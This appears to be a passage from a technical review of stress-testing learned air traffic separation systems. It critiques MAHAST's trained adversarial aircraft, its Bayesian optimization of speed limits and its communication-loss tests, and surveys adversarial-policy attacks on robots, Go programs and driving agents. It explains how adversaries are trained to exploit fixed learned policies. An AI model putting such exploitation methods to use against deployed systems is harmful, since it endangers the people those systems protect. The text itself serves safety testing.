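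In Brittain and Wei's own test, which had no adversary, only about 0.01 aircraft per episode failed. The rise from 0.01 to 2.02 supports Guo and colleagues' conclusion that learned separation systems can be vulnerable to unsafe actions by other aircraft. The size of the rise is less certain because the two tests used different sectors and aircraft types. The table also doesn't show how often DD-MARL fails in this sector with no adversaries, so some of the failures between two tested aircraft might have happened anyway.

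Even an adversary that changes speed at random loses separation with a tested aircraft in about half of the episodes. In the later communication-loss tests, an aircraft that simply holds its speed loses separation about as often. DD-MARL seems to start failing as soon as one aircraft stops giving way. This makes sense because in Brittain and Wei's training every neighbour was another copy of the same cooperative policy. Training an adversary raises its success rate from about 50% to about 90%, so more than half of a trained adversary's success requires no skill. These results don't show whether a better separation system could have avoided the failures.

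### Why five adversaries did no better than chance

With five adversaries, training gives almost no advantage, with a total of 5.30 for trained adversaries and 5.20 for random ones. The trained adversaries still had aircraft left to attack. If each of the five had reached a different tested aircraft, the count for pairs of an adversary and a tested aircraft would have been 10, but it was 4.97. The trained adversaries' success rate drops from 88% with two adversaries to 50% with five, while the random adversaries' rate changes little as their number grows, from 52% to 47% to 45%.

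A small part of this is due to how the total is calculated. It includes losses of separation between adversaries, which were more common among the random adversaries but are irrelevant to DD-MARL. Without them, the totals are still close, at 5.14 for the trained adversaries and 4.80 for the random ones.

A poor training run is a more likely explanation. In the communication-loss tests, Guo and colleagues flew five adversaries alongside a single aircraft that received no information about the others. The trained adversaries' count against tested aircraft rose from 4.97 to 7.41, while the random adversaries' count fell from 4.53 to 3.94. One uninformed aircraft among 30 can hardly make the trained adversaries so much more effective against the rest. The two results probably come from different networks, one of which learned much less than the other.

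Results in reinforcement learning often vary with the random numbers used in training, so researchers commonly train several times and report the spread. Guo and colleagues report one number per setting, without error bars or repeated training runs. In the tests with one and two adversaries, the trained adversaries' lead is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of 200 test episodes. A second training run could still produce a noticeably different number, and the result for five adversaries suggests that it might.

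### Do the adversaries cooperate?

Guo and colleagues also believe that pooled training encourages their adversaries to cooperate in pushing tested aircraft into unsafe moves. They use this to explain why, in most settings of the communication-loss tests, the trained adversaries caused more failures between two tested aircraft than the random ones did.

An adversary can cause such a failure without touching either aircraft. If it slows down sharply, the tested aircraft behind it has to slow down too, which may bring that aircraft too close to the next one or make it reach the crossing at the wrong moment. But adversaries don't need to cooperate to do this, since the count for pairs of tested aircraft is already 0.18 with a single trained adversary.

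The results for larger groups conflict. Two trained adversaries caused more of these failures than two random ones, 0.34 against 0.21. With five, where there should be the most opportunity to cooperate, the random adversaries caused more, 0.27 against 0.17. If the metric counts both aircraft in a pair, the trained adversaries caused 34 losses of separation against 21 in groups of two, and 17 against 27 in groups of five, over 200 episodes. If the failures are independent, differences this large would occur by chance about one time in ten and one time in six respectively, so neither is good evidence for or against cooperation.

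The reward gives a stronger reason for doubt. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) distinguishes between local and shared rewards. A local reward depends on an agent's own performance, which may not match the group's goal. If all agents share a reward, they get the same feedback, which promotes coordination but makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed. MAHAST uses a local reward, and PPO makes an action more probable when the adversary that took it did better than expected, so an adversary gains nothing by setting up a failure for a partner. Pooling the adversaries' experience spreads successful habits to all of them, but these are habits that helped individuals.

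Brittain and Wei made the same argument about DD-MARL, where it is more convincing. Every aircraft in DD-MARL was a learner, so any loss of separation penalized two of them a full point each, and the shared network could reduce its penalties by preventing all such failures. In MAHAST, a failure between two tested aircraft does not affect the adversaries' reward. An adversary might still learn to cause one as a side effect of chasing its own target.

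The adversaries may also rarely meet. If Guo and colleagues assigned roles at random in the test too, two adversaries among 30 aircraft would enter an average of 26 minutes apart if the arrival intervals apply to each route, or 52 minutes apart if they apply to the whole sector. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 130 nautical miles in 26 minutes, so one adversary might often leave the sector before the other arrives. When they do meet, neither receives a signal that the other is an adversary.

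A tester could settle the question by training a network with only one adversary per episode, then flying five copies of it together and comparing them with five adversaries trained as a group. If the group caused no more failures between tested aircraft than the copies did, cooperation would not be needed to explain those failures. Guo and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

Failures between two tested aircraft deserve attention, whatever their cause, because they may show a weakness in how the copies of DD-MARL coordinate. Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as one that arises from incompatible choices among the agents, not from one agent's inability to act well alone. They argue that most tests of cooperative systems disturb the agents and neglect failures that occur without interference. Their method, DisQ, uses no adversary. It compares the agents' predictions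 of future reward at the start of a test and runs the test only if the predictions differ by more than a set amount. In most of their experiments on four simple benchmarks, this exposed more failures than random or genetic search alone. DisQ needs access to the agents' internal predictions and is designed for agents that use them to choose actions, so it would not suit DD-MARL.

### Adversarial policies

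Researchers outside aviation had already trained one agent to make another fail. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used games between two simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had already trained through self-play, practising against versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze the runner's policy and used PPO to train a new blocker against it for only 20 million steps. The new blocker could observe the runner's actions but not its network weights.

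The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, ordinary position. The runner won 99% of its games against the same blocker after this change, which showed that the blocker had been winning because its posture confused the runner's network, not because it physically got in the way.

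The attack on DD-MARL has the same structure. The victim is a fixed, already trained policy, and PPO trains an adversary that can influence it only by moving in the same environment. But the random baselines suggest that the failures have a different cause. In the blocking game, an opponent that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behavior alone did not defeat the runner. Random aircraft in MAHAST succeed about half the time. This is closer to the penalty shootout in the same collection of games, where random and limp opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time.

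A tester could repeat the masking experiment with aircraft by replacing the adversary's position and speed in DD-MARL's input with those of an ordinary aircraft. Fewer failures would mean that the adversary had been misleading the network, while more failures would mean that DD-MARL's responses to the adversary had been helping. The second result seems more likely. Gleave and colleagues found that victims were harder to fool when the adversary controlled fewer of their inputs, although the study compared only two types of robot body, with 15 and 24 such inputs. An aircraft on a fixed route controls even fewer, because its neighbours receive only a few numbers about it.

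Gleave and colleagues also avoided tasks like driving. Their games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an optimal player can guarantee itself some average result against any opponent, so a victim that does worse must have a weakness. Drivers have no such guarantee because everyone's safety depends on some cooperation from others, so even the best possible driver may be exploitable. Air traffic is similar. A high success rate for adversaries in MAHAST therefore doesn't show by itself that DD-MARL could have done better.

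### From Go to road traffic

Adversarial policies also work against much stronger systems. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes adversaries trained to play against KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. They won more than 97% of their games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, although they did not play Go well. Human experts could learn and use the trick, and the same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. KataGo's excellent average play had not shown this weakness, just as DD-MARL's nearly perfect score in ordinary traffic did not show how it responds to uncooperative aircraft.

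Retraining offers only partial protection. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the blocker that had beaten it, which cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A newly trained blocker then beat the retrained runner by tripping it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs, and newly trained adversaries beat all three.

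These contests have a single adversary and a single victim. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the MAHAST setting by training groups of adversaries as bystanders, which take no direct part in the victims' task and influence them only through the shared environment. In a driving simulator, these adversaries reduced the victims' success rate by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. Adding adversaries made the attack more effective, whereas going from two to five in MAHAST gave disappointing results.

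Peng and colleagues also use a different reward, based on the damage the victims suffer and the delay to their task. An adversary can therefore be rewarded for a failure it was not directly involved in. Rewarding all MAHAST adversaries for every loss of separation between two tested aircraft could create the same incentive. They would then have a reason to cooperate, which the present reward does not give them, but it would be harder for the network to learn which adversary's action had helped.

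Zhou's *Aggressiveness-regulated Multi-agent Stress Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also applies multi-agent reinforcement learning to road traffic, to find rare, high-risk situations in simulation. It is closer in purpose to MAHAST than the attacks on game-playing programs are, because its goal is to find weaknesses before deployment.

### Later work by the same researchers

Guo, Brittain and Wei presented MAHAST at an avionics conference in Barcelona in October 2023. It is also one of three parts of Guo's dissertation, *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance*. Another part adds a safety module that helps a trained separation system cope better with unfamiliar airspace without further training. The module estimates how uncertain the network is and varies the network's inputs during flight. The third part approximates the network with a small decision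 tree that can be used to explain each action to a user.

Guo finished his doctorate that year and moved to Amazon, according to George Washington University. The publication list for Wei's group at the university, which runs to 2024, contains no further papers on stress testing separation systems. Brittain went on to work on the separation systems themselves, including the attention-based one for air taxis.

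In July 2024, Wei's group tested a learned separation function on real drones at Fort Devens in Massachusetts, according to George Washington University's *GW-NASA System Wide Safety (SWS) Collaboration Advances GW Aviation Safety Research*. The team used several types of drone and built different hazards into the missions. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) cites another 2026 paper, co-written by Wei, on keeping small drones apart when GPS signals are weak or false. As next steps for their transformer-based system, Aziz and Wei suggest training with more crossing routes, allowing changes of heading or altitude, and modifying the reward, but they do not include tests with adversarial aircraft.

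## Choosing the traffic conditions as well as the manoeuvres

The dynamic solver trains its adversaries under fixed conditions, with the same routes, arrival intervals and speed limits in every episode. MAHAST's static solver has no adversaries and changes the conditions instead. Before each episode, it picks a setting, such as the minimum speed for aircraft. All 30 aircraft then fly under DD-MARL, so an uncooperative aircraft cannot cause a loss of separation.

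Guo and colleagues vary only the speed limits in their tests of this solver. DD-MARL can control only speed, so these limits determine how much it can do to resolve a conflict.

### A statistical model of the failures

Scoring one setting takes several episodes, each with more than an hour of simulated traffic. The minimum speed alone can take any value from 156 to 280 knots, so the tester cannot try every setting. Bayesian optimization is a method for searches in which each trial takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to choose the next setting, runs the simulator with that setting, and adds the result to the model.

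The model in MAHAST is a Gaussian process. It starts with a family of curves that could relate the failed-aircraft count to the minimum speed, some more probable than others, and keeps only those that pass through the measured points. At an untested minimum speed, the values of the remaining curves follow a normal distribution. Its mean μ is the best guess at the count, and its standard deviation σ expresses the uncertainty.

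The tester has to supply a covariance function K, which states how closely the results at two settings should be related. If X contains the settings tested so far and f their measured counts, the prediction for a new setting x is

μ(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ f

σ²(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the measured counts. The variance is the uncertainty before any test, minus the amount by which the tests have reduced uncertainty about x.

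The static solver tries the setting with the highest value of

μ(x) + kσ(x)

where k is a number the tester chooses. This sum is known as the upper confidence bound. With k at zero, the solver would always go where the model predicts the most failures, and might spend every trial around an early find. A large k sends it to settings it knows little about. The tree search in the ACAS X tests used a similar bonus, but speeds, unlike random seeds, have a meaningful order, so a result at 200 knots says a lot about 205.

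Suppose the tester has tried only one setting, a minimum speed of 200 knots, and measured a count of 1.0. Let K(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 800) for two minimum speeds a and b, so that K is 1 for identical settings and almost 0 for settings 60 knots apart. The solver must now choose between 210 and 260 knots. (Guo and colleagues publish neither their covariance function nor their k, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

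| Candidate | K with the tested setting | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 knots | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 260 knots | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.01 |

With k = 1, the solver tries 210 knots, close to the failures already found. With k = 2, it tries 260 knots. The predicted mean at 260 knots is almost zero because the formula defaults to a count of zero where no tested setting is near, so it doesn't indicate that this setting is safe.

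The published formula also treats every measured count as exact. At a setting the solver has already tested, σ is zero, so a count that was high by luck stays in the model at full value. Testers usually allow for this by adding a noise term to K(X, X), which represents how much repeated measurements at the same setting could differ.

### Narrower speed limits

In the first test, the static solver varied only the minimum speed, between 156 and 280 knots. The highest failed-aircraft count it found was 1.60, compared with 1.00 for a baseline that drew minimum speeds uniformly from the same range. For roughly the first ten trials, the solver tried widely separated speeds, and its best count kept rising. It then concentrated on a narrow range, where the best count rose again.

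The second test also varied the maximum speed, between 300 and 346 knots. The highest count of lost aircraft rose to 5.40, compared with 2.60 for uniform sampling. Even with no adversaries, DD-MARL lost about as many aircraft at its worst setting as it did with five trained adversaries under the standard limits.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. If one aircraft slows to the minimum speed while another speeds up to the maximum, the gap between them can grow by 3 nautical miles in just under a minute under the original limits of 156 and 346 knots. This ignores altitude and the time needed to accelerate. With a minimum of 280 knots, the same increase takes nearly three minutes. If the maximum also drops to 300, it takes nine minutes, or 45 decisions. The narrow range makes it harder for one aircraft to catch up with another on the same route, so most of the failures under these limits probably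 happened at the crossing.

DD-MARL may never have trained under such limits. Brittain and Wei had trained it on a different type of aircraft, and Guo and colleagues do not state which speed ranges it learned with. The observation they describe does not include the lowest or highest speed available, so the network gets no direct information that "slow down" now means 280 knots instead of 156. If it learned to slow down only a few minutes before a crossing, it will now start too late.

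That would be a weakness in the network, and training on a wider variety of speed limits could help. But the same counts could arise if no system that controls only speed can separate this traffic when speeds may differ by just 20 knots. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by training a second copy of DD-MARL under the narrow limits. If the copy failed just as often, unfamiliarity would not be the problem. Guo and colleagues did not make this comparison or report which speeds produced their best counts, so an engineer cannot tell what to repair.

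They suggest that the gap between the solver and the baseline was wider with two speed limits than with one because a two-dimensional range may be too complex for uniform sampling. This is plausible, particularly if the worst settings lie in one corner of the range. Combinations that leave less than 40 knots between the minimum and maximum make up only 3.5% of the possible settings, so uniform sampling would hit one about once in 29 trials. A solver that learns from earlier results would reach them much sooner.

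An engineer might also have guessed that corner without any search, and trying all four corners of the range takes four trials. Trying the corners would have been a more demanding baseline than random guessing, because it would have shown whether Bayesian optimization finds anything that common sense would miss.

### The best of many trials

The counts of 1.60 and 5.40 are not comparable to those in the dynamic solver's tests, which were averages over 200 episodes under one set of conditions. The static solver's counts are the highest it found at any setting it tried, so they describe the worst conditions in the search, not how DD-MARL generally performs when speed limits vary.

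Guo and colleagues do not state how many episodes they ran at each setting, but it may have been ten. All six best counts from the static and hybrid tests (1.60, 1.00, 5.40, 2.60, 7.00 and 4.80) are multiples of 0.2. If each loss of separation adds two failed aircraft, averages over ten episodes would always be multiples of 0.2, whereas averages over 200 episodes could end in any hundredth. If so, 1.60 means eight losses of separation in ten episodes and the baseline's 1.00 means five, so the solver's advantage in the first test is only three losses. Its advantage in the second test is more convincing, at 27 losses against 13.

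Choosing the most dangerous setting from many short trials also exaggerates the risk. Suppose 20 settings all have a true average of five losses of separation per ten episodes. If losses occur independently, at least one setting will show nine or more about three times in four, just by chance. The tester would then report at least 1.8 times the true rate. The comparison with the baseline can still be fair if the baseline gets equally many trials, because it benefits from the same luck, but the absolute numbers are less trustworthy. Running a few hundred new episodes at the chosen setting would remove the exaggeration.

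### Choosing conditions and training adversaries together

The hybrid solver looks for failures that need both unusual conditions and uncooperative aircraft. Its upper level uses the upper confidence bound to pick a minimum speed between 156 and 280 knots and a number of adversaries (one, two or five). Its lower level is a PPO network, like the one in the dynamic solver, that learns the adversaries' manoeuvres. After each test, the solver feeds the failures it found back to both levels.

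The hybrid solver's best count was 7.00. The baseline, which picked the settings and the adversaries' actions at random, reached 4.80. Guo and colleagues conclude that the solver is effective at finding failures caused by a combination of factors.

The result doesn't establish that the combination matters. Five trained adversaries had already produced an average count of 5.30 with standard speed limits, and changing the minimum speed without any adversaries had produced a best count of 1.60, which gives a sum of 6.90. If adversaries and unusual speed limits made each other more dangerous, the hybrid solver should have found clearly more than that sum. Adversaries could also do better without new speed limits, since five of them reached an average of 7.41 against tested aircraft alone in one of the communication-loss tests.

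The baseline's score is also odd, because its best count of 4.80 is lower than the average of 5.20 for five random adversaries under the standard limits. A search over many settings should do better than the average result of one setting it could have chosen. The search may have run only a few trials, but the two factors may also work against each other. A higher minimum speed presumably applies to the adversaries too, which would prevent them from slowing down sharply in front of a follower. Raising the minimum to 280 knots reduces the fastest speed at which one aircraft can close in on another from 190 to 66 knots.

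The baseline replaced both levels with random choices, so it is also unclear which level produced the advantage. Testing random settings with trained adversaries, and optimized settings with random adversaries, would have separated the two effects. The published total again includes failures between adversaries, and the upper level can raise that total by always choosing five adversaries.

Guo and colleagues report that the hybrid solver became trapped in several local optima, which are settings that beat everything close to them although better ones exist elsewhere. They suggest that the complexity of the two-dimensional search may be responsible. They infer the trapping from a plot of the best count so far, which stayed flat for long stretches. Such a plot also has flat stretches when a search is working normally, because new records become rarer as the trials go on.

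If the search was trapped, the units of the two variables may have contributed. Guo and colleagues give 128 as the largest possible distance between two settings. This equals the 124-knot range of minimum speeds plus the four steps from one adversary to five, which suggests that they counted one extra adversary the same as one knot. If their Gaussian process did too, going from one adversary to five would count as a change of only 4 knots. In the worked example above, K is 0.98 for settings 4 knots apart, so the model would predict nearly the same count with one adversary as with five. In the dynamic solver's tests, those counts were 2.02 and 5.30. Rescaling both variables to run from 0 to 1 would avoid the problem.

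The lower level creates another difficulty because a Gaussian process assumes that each setting has one underlying failure count. If the adversaries continue to learn from one trial to the next, the same setting will produce more failures late in the search than early on, and the search may drop a dangerous setting because it was tested while the adversaries were still unskilled. Training new adversaries from scratch for every setting would fix this but would take much more computation. Guo and colleagues do not state which approach they used.

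### Settings chosen for drone traffic

The hybrid solver's adversaries observe the tested aircraft every 12 seconds and can change their plans in response. Other methods of setting up hazardous traffic, including the static solver, fix everything before the run, so they cannot respond to the tested system while it is flying. Some do use the outcome of one run to prepare the next.

The static solver has a predecessor in drone traffic management. *Stress Testing of UAS Traffic Management Decision Making Systems* (2020), by Yang, Egorov and colleagues, concerns the network of services that would coordinate delivery drones and air taxis. Wei, the senior member of the MAHAST team, co-wrote it. According to Guo and colleagues, it used optimization to find the settings that led to the most failures and then revised those settings to make the system safer, whereas MAHAST only finds the failures.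 Revising the settings makes sense in drone traffic, where the system's operator may be able to decide how densely drones fly or how far apart they must stay. It helps less when the dangerous setting is something nobody controls, such as the wind.

Two members of that team later used random sampling for a related question. *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction* (Evans, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) studies how far drones can avoid collisions by coordinating their flight plans in advance, so that their reserved volumes of airspace do not overlap. The work builds on random (Monte Carlo) simulation, which can estimate how often collisions would happen overall, while a search for the worst setting cannot.

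### Breeding crowded traffic

A genetic algorithm searches by imitating selective breeding. It scores a population of candidates, keeps the best, combines them in pairs, makes a few random changes and repeats. Researchers used one to generate realistic air traffic as early as 2002. *A Mutation Analysis-Based Approach for Testing Coordination Mechanisms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Boukelloul, Dehimi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a simulated controller for en route traffic. The controller uses hand-written rules rather than a neural network. It receives the complete flight paths of 20 aircraft, looks for conflicts and removes them by changing altitudes.

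Each candidate in the population is a traffic scenario made up of 20 flight paths, each with 8 to 32 waypoints. Its score rises with the number of waypoints at which another aircraft comes too close and with the number of aircraft involved. Boukelloul and colleagues switched the controller off while the scenarios evolved, because it would have removed the conflicts that the algorithm was meant to produce. The 100 random starting scenarios contained two conflicts in total, and after 150 generations the best scenario alone contained 428.

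They then switched the controller back on, and it resolved 417 of the 428 conflicts, or 97.4%. This counts as a "coordination failure" on their rating scale, because conflicts remained after the maximum ten rounds of adjustments. The six most difficult of the 14 scenarios they ran also count as coordination failures.

The controller sends out its latest instructions rather than its best ones, a fault visible in the round-by-round results but not in the percentage. It had resolved 418 conflicts after the first round, but its adjustments in the second round created new ones and the number fell to 410. The remaining eight rounds only brought it back to 417, so the nine extra rounds left the traffic slightly worse off. Saving the best plan so far would be a simple fix.

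Some of the remaining 11 conflicts may have been impossible to resolve. The controller could not turn or delay aircraft, and the altitudes it could assign ranged from 20,000 to 51,000 feet. The last adjustments all concerned the starting points of flights, at altitudes between about 46,000 and 51,000 feet. Some aircraft in the study need 2,000 feet of vertical separation. At that spacing, the controller had only 16 levels to assign, too few for 20 aircraft in the same place at the same time.

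The study also gives inconsistent separation distances. Its description of air traffic rules lists horizontal minimums of 3 to 10 nautical miles, but its table of simulation parameters lists 500 nautical miles laterally and 1,000 along the route. If the program used the larger values, many of the 428 conflicts were between aircraft that a real controller would consider far apart.

Because the controller was off during the search, the genetic algorithm had no information about how the controller behaves, and it searched for crowded traffic rather than the controller's weak points. The same scenarios can therefore test several controllers fairly, since the algorithm did not tailor them to any one of them. However, a controller may cope easily with 400 simple conflicts and fail on an awkward arrangement of three aircraft, which this search would score far too low to keep.

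### Traffic written by language models

Language models can generate traffic scenarios from a written request. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for generating scenarios to train controllers and validate changes in procedures, because experts currently design these scenarios by hand. The method converts a map of the sector into a simple graph with points 20 nautical miles apart. The language model receives the graph and a request, such as four aircraft of which two should cross paths, and returns each aircraft's entry time, route, speed and altitudes. A simulator then runs the scenario.

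Gould and colleagues counted an interaction when two aircraft at overlapping altitudes would come within 20 nautical miles of each other, far more than any separation minimum. The best models could reliably prevent interactions. GPT-5 placed 30 aircraft in each of ten sectors with no interactions, while random placement produced an average of 28.4 interacting pairs. Creating a requested number of interactions, which a stress test requires, was much harder. When asked for one to five interacting pairs among ten aircraft, most models did little better than random placement. These models date from August 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

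One example does resemble an adversary's reasoning. Gould and colleagues asked the model to make an existing interaction harder to resolve. A controller might have resolved the original by sending one aircraft up to 28,000 feet, so the model added another aircraft at that level. It blocked a solution that a sensible controller would choose, without observing any particular controller, and no separation system was involved. The models sometimes corrected their mistakes after feedback, but the feedback was about whether the traffic matched the request. To turn the method into a stress test, a tester would have to run the separation system on each scenario and report its failures to the model, which would then respond between runs, much as the static solver does.

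*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes HaGen, which works at an earlier stage, before any simulation, and produces possible incidents for safety analysts to review. The analyst specifies an outcome, such as the crew taking evasive action. The language model then lists contributing factors such as weather, flight phase and human error, and writes an account of how they led to that outcome. Mascia and colleagues took their examples and test cases from the reports that pilots and controllers submit voluntarily to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

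In the selected configuration, which used a small open model, 13% of the outputs were invalid because they broke the required format, used values that were not allowed or described a different outcome. A second version, HaGen+, uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose the factors and the language model only to write the account. This removed the invalid outputs, since the algorithm can select only permitted values. A valid output may still make no operational sense, so an analyst has to check it.

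HaGen does not produce flight paths and never interacts with a separation system. It also omits the report fields that describe a second aircraft, because Mascia and colleagues wanted shorter prompts and consider incidents with several aircraft rare. HaGen therefore cannot specify the geometry of a loss of separation. Its lists of factors could still help a tester decide what a solver should vary. MAHAST's static solver varies speed limits, whereas one incident report that Mascia and colleagues reproduce combines icing, darkness, failed navigation equipment and a breakdown in communication.

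## Aircraft with missing or false information

Failed navigation equipment and broken communication leave a separation system with missing or false information about the traffic. A network such as DD-MARL acts only on its observations, so it can choose the wrong speed even when every other aircraft flies sensibly.

Suppose two aircraft are due to reach a crossing at the same time. If one is an adversary, it may adjust its speed so that they still meet, and the other aircraft's data shows this. This case tests how the system handles an uncooperative neighbour. If one aircraft's receiver has failed, that aircraft has no data about the other and no reason to slow down, which tests how the remaining traffic copes when an aircraft stops reacting. If an aircraft instead receives a false position that places the other ten miles further back, it may speed up. This tests whether the system can stay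 safe with a wrong picture of the traffic. False data is hard to notice because the observation looks complete.

MAHAST covers hostile movement and missing data in the same episodes. Other researchers, most of whom study drones, have worked on false data.

### Aircraft that receive nothing

For these tests, Guo and colleagues added aircraft that cannot receive information about the surrounding traffic. They judged it reasonable for such an aircraft to avoid changing speed, so the affected aircraft keep their speed constant. The tests cover all 12 combinations of one, two or five adversaries with one, two, five or ten affected aircraft. DD-MARL controls the rest of the 30 aircraft. Each combination ran for 200 episodes with trained adversaries and, for comparison, with random ones. The table shows the number of failed aircraft with trained adversaries, followed by the number with random ones.

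| Affected aircraft | 1 adversary | 2 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 / 2.31 | 3.14 / 3.26 | 9.11 / 5.56 |
| 2 | 3.73 / 2.89 | 6.03 / 3.81 | 10.58 / 6.44 |
| 5 | 6.08 / 5.42 | 7.36 / 6.12 | 10.23 / 8.16 |
| 10 | 8.09 / 7.28 | 9.58 / 7.60 | 13.12 / 9.27 |

The trained adversaries had the higher total in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was the combination of two adversaries and one affected aircraft, where the trained adversaries' count against tested aircraft was only 1.88, compared with 3.52 when no aircraft had lost communication. This low count suggests another poor training run.

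For any fixed number of affected aircraft, more adversaries always led to more failures. This was true of both trained and random adversaries, so it shows only that more uncooperative aircraft cause more failures. Guo and colleagues take it as evidence that the dynamic solver works under communication loss, but the gap between trained and random adversaries, with the same numbers of adversaries and affected aircraft, is better evidence.

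The totals also include failures that do not involve DD-MARL. With five trained adversaries and ten affected aircraft, 4.24 of the 13.12 failed aircraft, almost a third, come from pairs without a tested aircraft. Most of these are adversaries that lost separation with an affected aircraft. The adversaries earn the full reward for this, even though affected aircraft always hold their speed and so cannot get out of the way.

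### One adversary and ten affected aircraft

With one adversary and ten affected aircraft, 19 aircraft remain under DD-MARL. The last column below shows the losses of separation per possible pair, assuming, as before, that each loss adds two failed aircraft to the count.

| Pair | Possible pairs | Count, trained adversary | Count, random adversary | Losses per 1,000 possible pairs (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
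| Affected and tested aircraft | 190 | 5.48 | 5.38 | 14.4 |
| Adversary and tested aircraft | 19 | 1.11 | 0.71 | 29.2 |
| Adversary and affected aircraft | 10 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 34.5 |
| Two affected aircraft | 45 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 7.4 |
| Two tested aircraft | 171 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Total | 435 | 8.09 | 7.28 | 9.3 |

About two thirds of the failed aircraft (5.48 of 8.09) come from pairs of one affected and one tested aircraft. The figure for the random adversary is almost the same (5.38), so these failures do not depend on the adversary's skill. Most of them would probably occur without an adversary, but Guo and colleagues do not report a run without one.

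The trained adversary lost separation with at least one aircraft in about 90% of episodes, compared with 55% for the random adversary. But it is only one of eleven uncooperative aircraft, so training it adds less than one failed aircraft to the total.

DD-MARL keeps its own aircraft apart very well, which fits its training among copies of itself. Two tested aircraft are about 35 times less likely to lose separation from each other than a tested aircraft and an affected one.

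More surprisingly, two affected aircraft lose separation about half as often as a mixed pair, in which DD-MARL controls one of the aircraft. This happens even though neither affected aircraft reacts to the other. In all six runs with ten affected aircraft, mixed pairs lose separation 1.7 to 2 times as often. The comparison assumes that Guo and colleagues chose the affected aircraft at random, so that both types of pair are equally likely to be close together.

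This doesn't necessarily mean that DD-MARL's decisions are worse than doing nothing. If all aircraft enter at similar speeds, two that hold their speed never catch up with each other on the same route and can only meet at the crossing. A tested aircraft may slow down for crossing traffic, and an affected aircraft behind it will then close in, which would give mixed pairs another way to fail. Guo and colleagues do not publish separate figures for losses at the crossing and losses along a route, which would show whether this is the reason.

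### Can tested aircraft see the affected ones?

Guo and colleagues do not make clear whether DD-MARL receives the affected aircraft's positions and speeds, which determines how far these failures count against it. In their general description of the simulation, every aircraft's state is available to all the others. For the communication-loss tests, they say that affected aircraft cannot receive information, but they also call them agents that "cannot communicate", which could mean that the aircraft stop sending it too.

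If the affected aircraft still send their data, DD-MARL is failing to avoid highly predictable neighbours. That would suggest a weakness in the network, at least where a change of speed could have kept the aircraft apart. If they send nothing, the tested aircraft cannot detect them. The count of 5.48 would then measure the effect of the missing data, and engineers would need a second source of positions, such as radar, more than a better network.

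The results don't show whether DD-MARL received the state of the affected aircraft. A single affected aircraft flying with one adversary lost separation with a tested aircraft in 49% to 52% of episodes. This is about as often as the lone random adversary did in the earlier tests, where DD-MARL certainly received the adversary's state. Receiving an uncooperative aircraft's state clearly doesn't ensure separation from it, so DD-MARL may well have received the affected aircraft's state too. A tester could find out by running the same combination with and without the affected aircraft in DD-MARL's input.

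### Failures between tested aircraft

In nine of the 12 combinations, the trained adversaries also caused more losses of separation between two tested aircraft than the random ones did. Some of the differences are tiny, but over all 12 combinations, the counts imply 296 such losses with trained adversaries and 193 with random ones, in 2,400 episodes each. A difference of this size is very unlikely to come from chance in the test episodes.

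If cooperation among the adversaries were the main cause, as Guo and colleagues believe, the effect should grow faster than the number of adversaries. Across 800 episodes each, the trained adversaries caused 16 more of these losses than the random ones when flying alone, 31 more in pairs and 56 more in groups of five. Adversaries that each disturbed the traffic independently would produce roughly this pattern. However, the figure for a single adversary is uncertain, and groups of five leave fewer tested aircraft that could fail.

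Guo and colleagues also find no clear pattern of failures between tested aircraft increasing with the number of affected aircraft, and conclude that DD-MARL can still keep its aircraft apart to some degree. The raw counts understate the effect because every additional affected aircraft replaces a tested one. With one adversary, going from one affected aircraft to ten reduces the number of possible pairs of tested aircraft from 378 to 171. If the risk per pair stayed the same, the number of failures would fall by more than half. In five of the six series (three group sizes, each with trained and random adversaries), the risk per pair is higher with ten affected aircraft than with one. Each figure rests on no more than 27 losses, so this is only weak evidence that affected aircraft also disturb the traffic around them.

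### False data at the moments that matter

MAHAST never gives an aircraft false data. *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), tests how false data affects a controller for a single aircraft that chooses its own path to a destination. (This is not the group that attacked Go programs.) The aircraft has to pass through traffic on fixed routes and can change both speed and heading. The other aircraft hold a constant speed and heading, so the test measures the effect of false data without any hostile movement.

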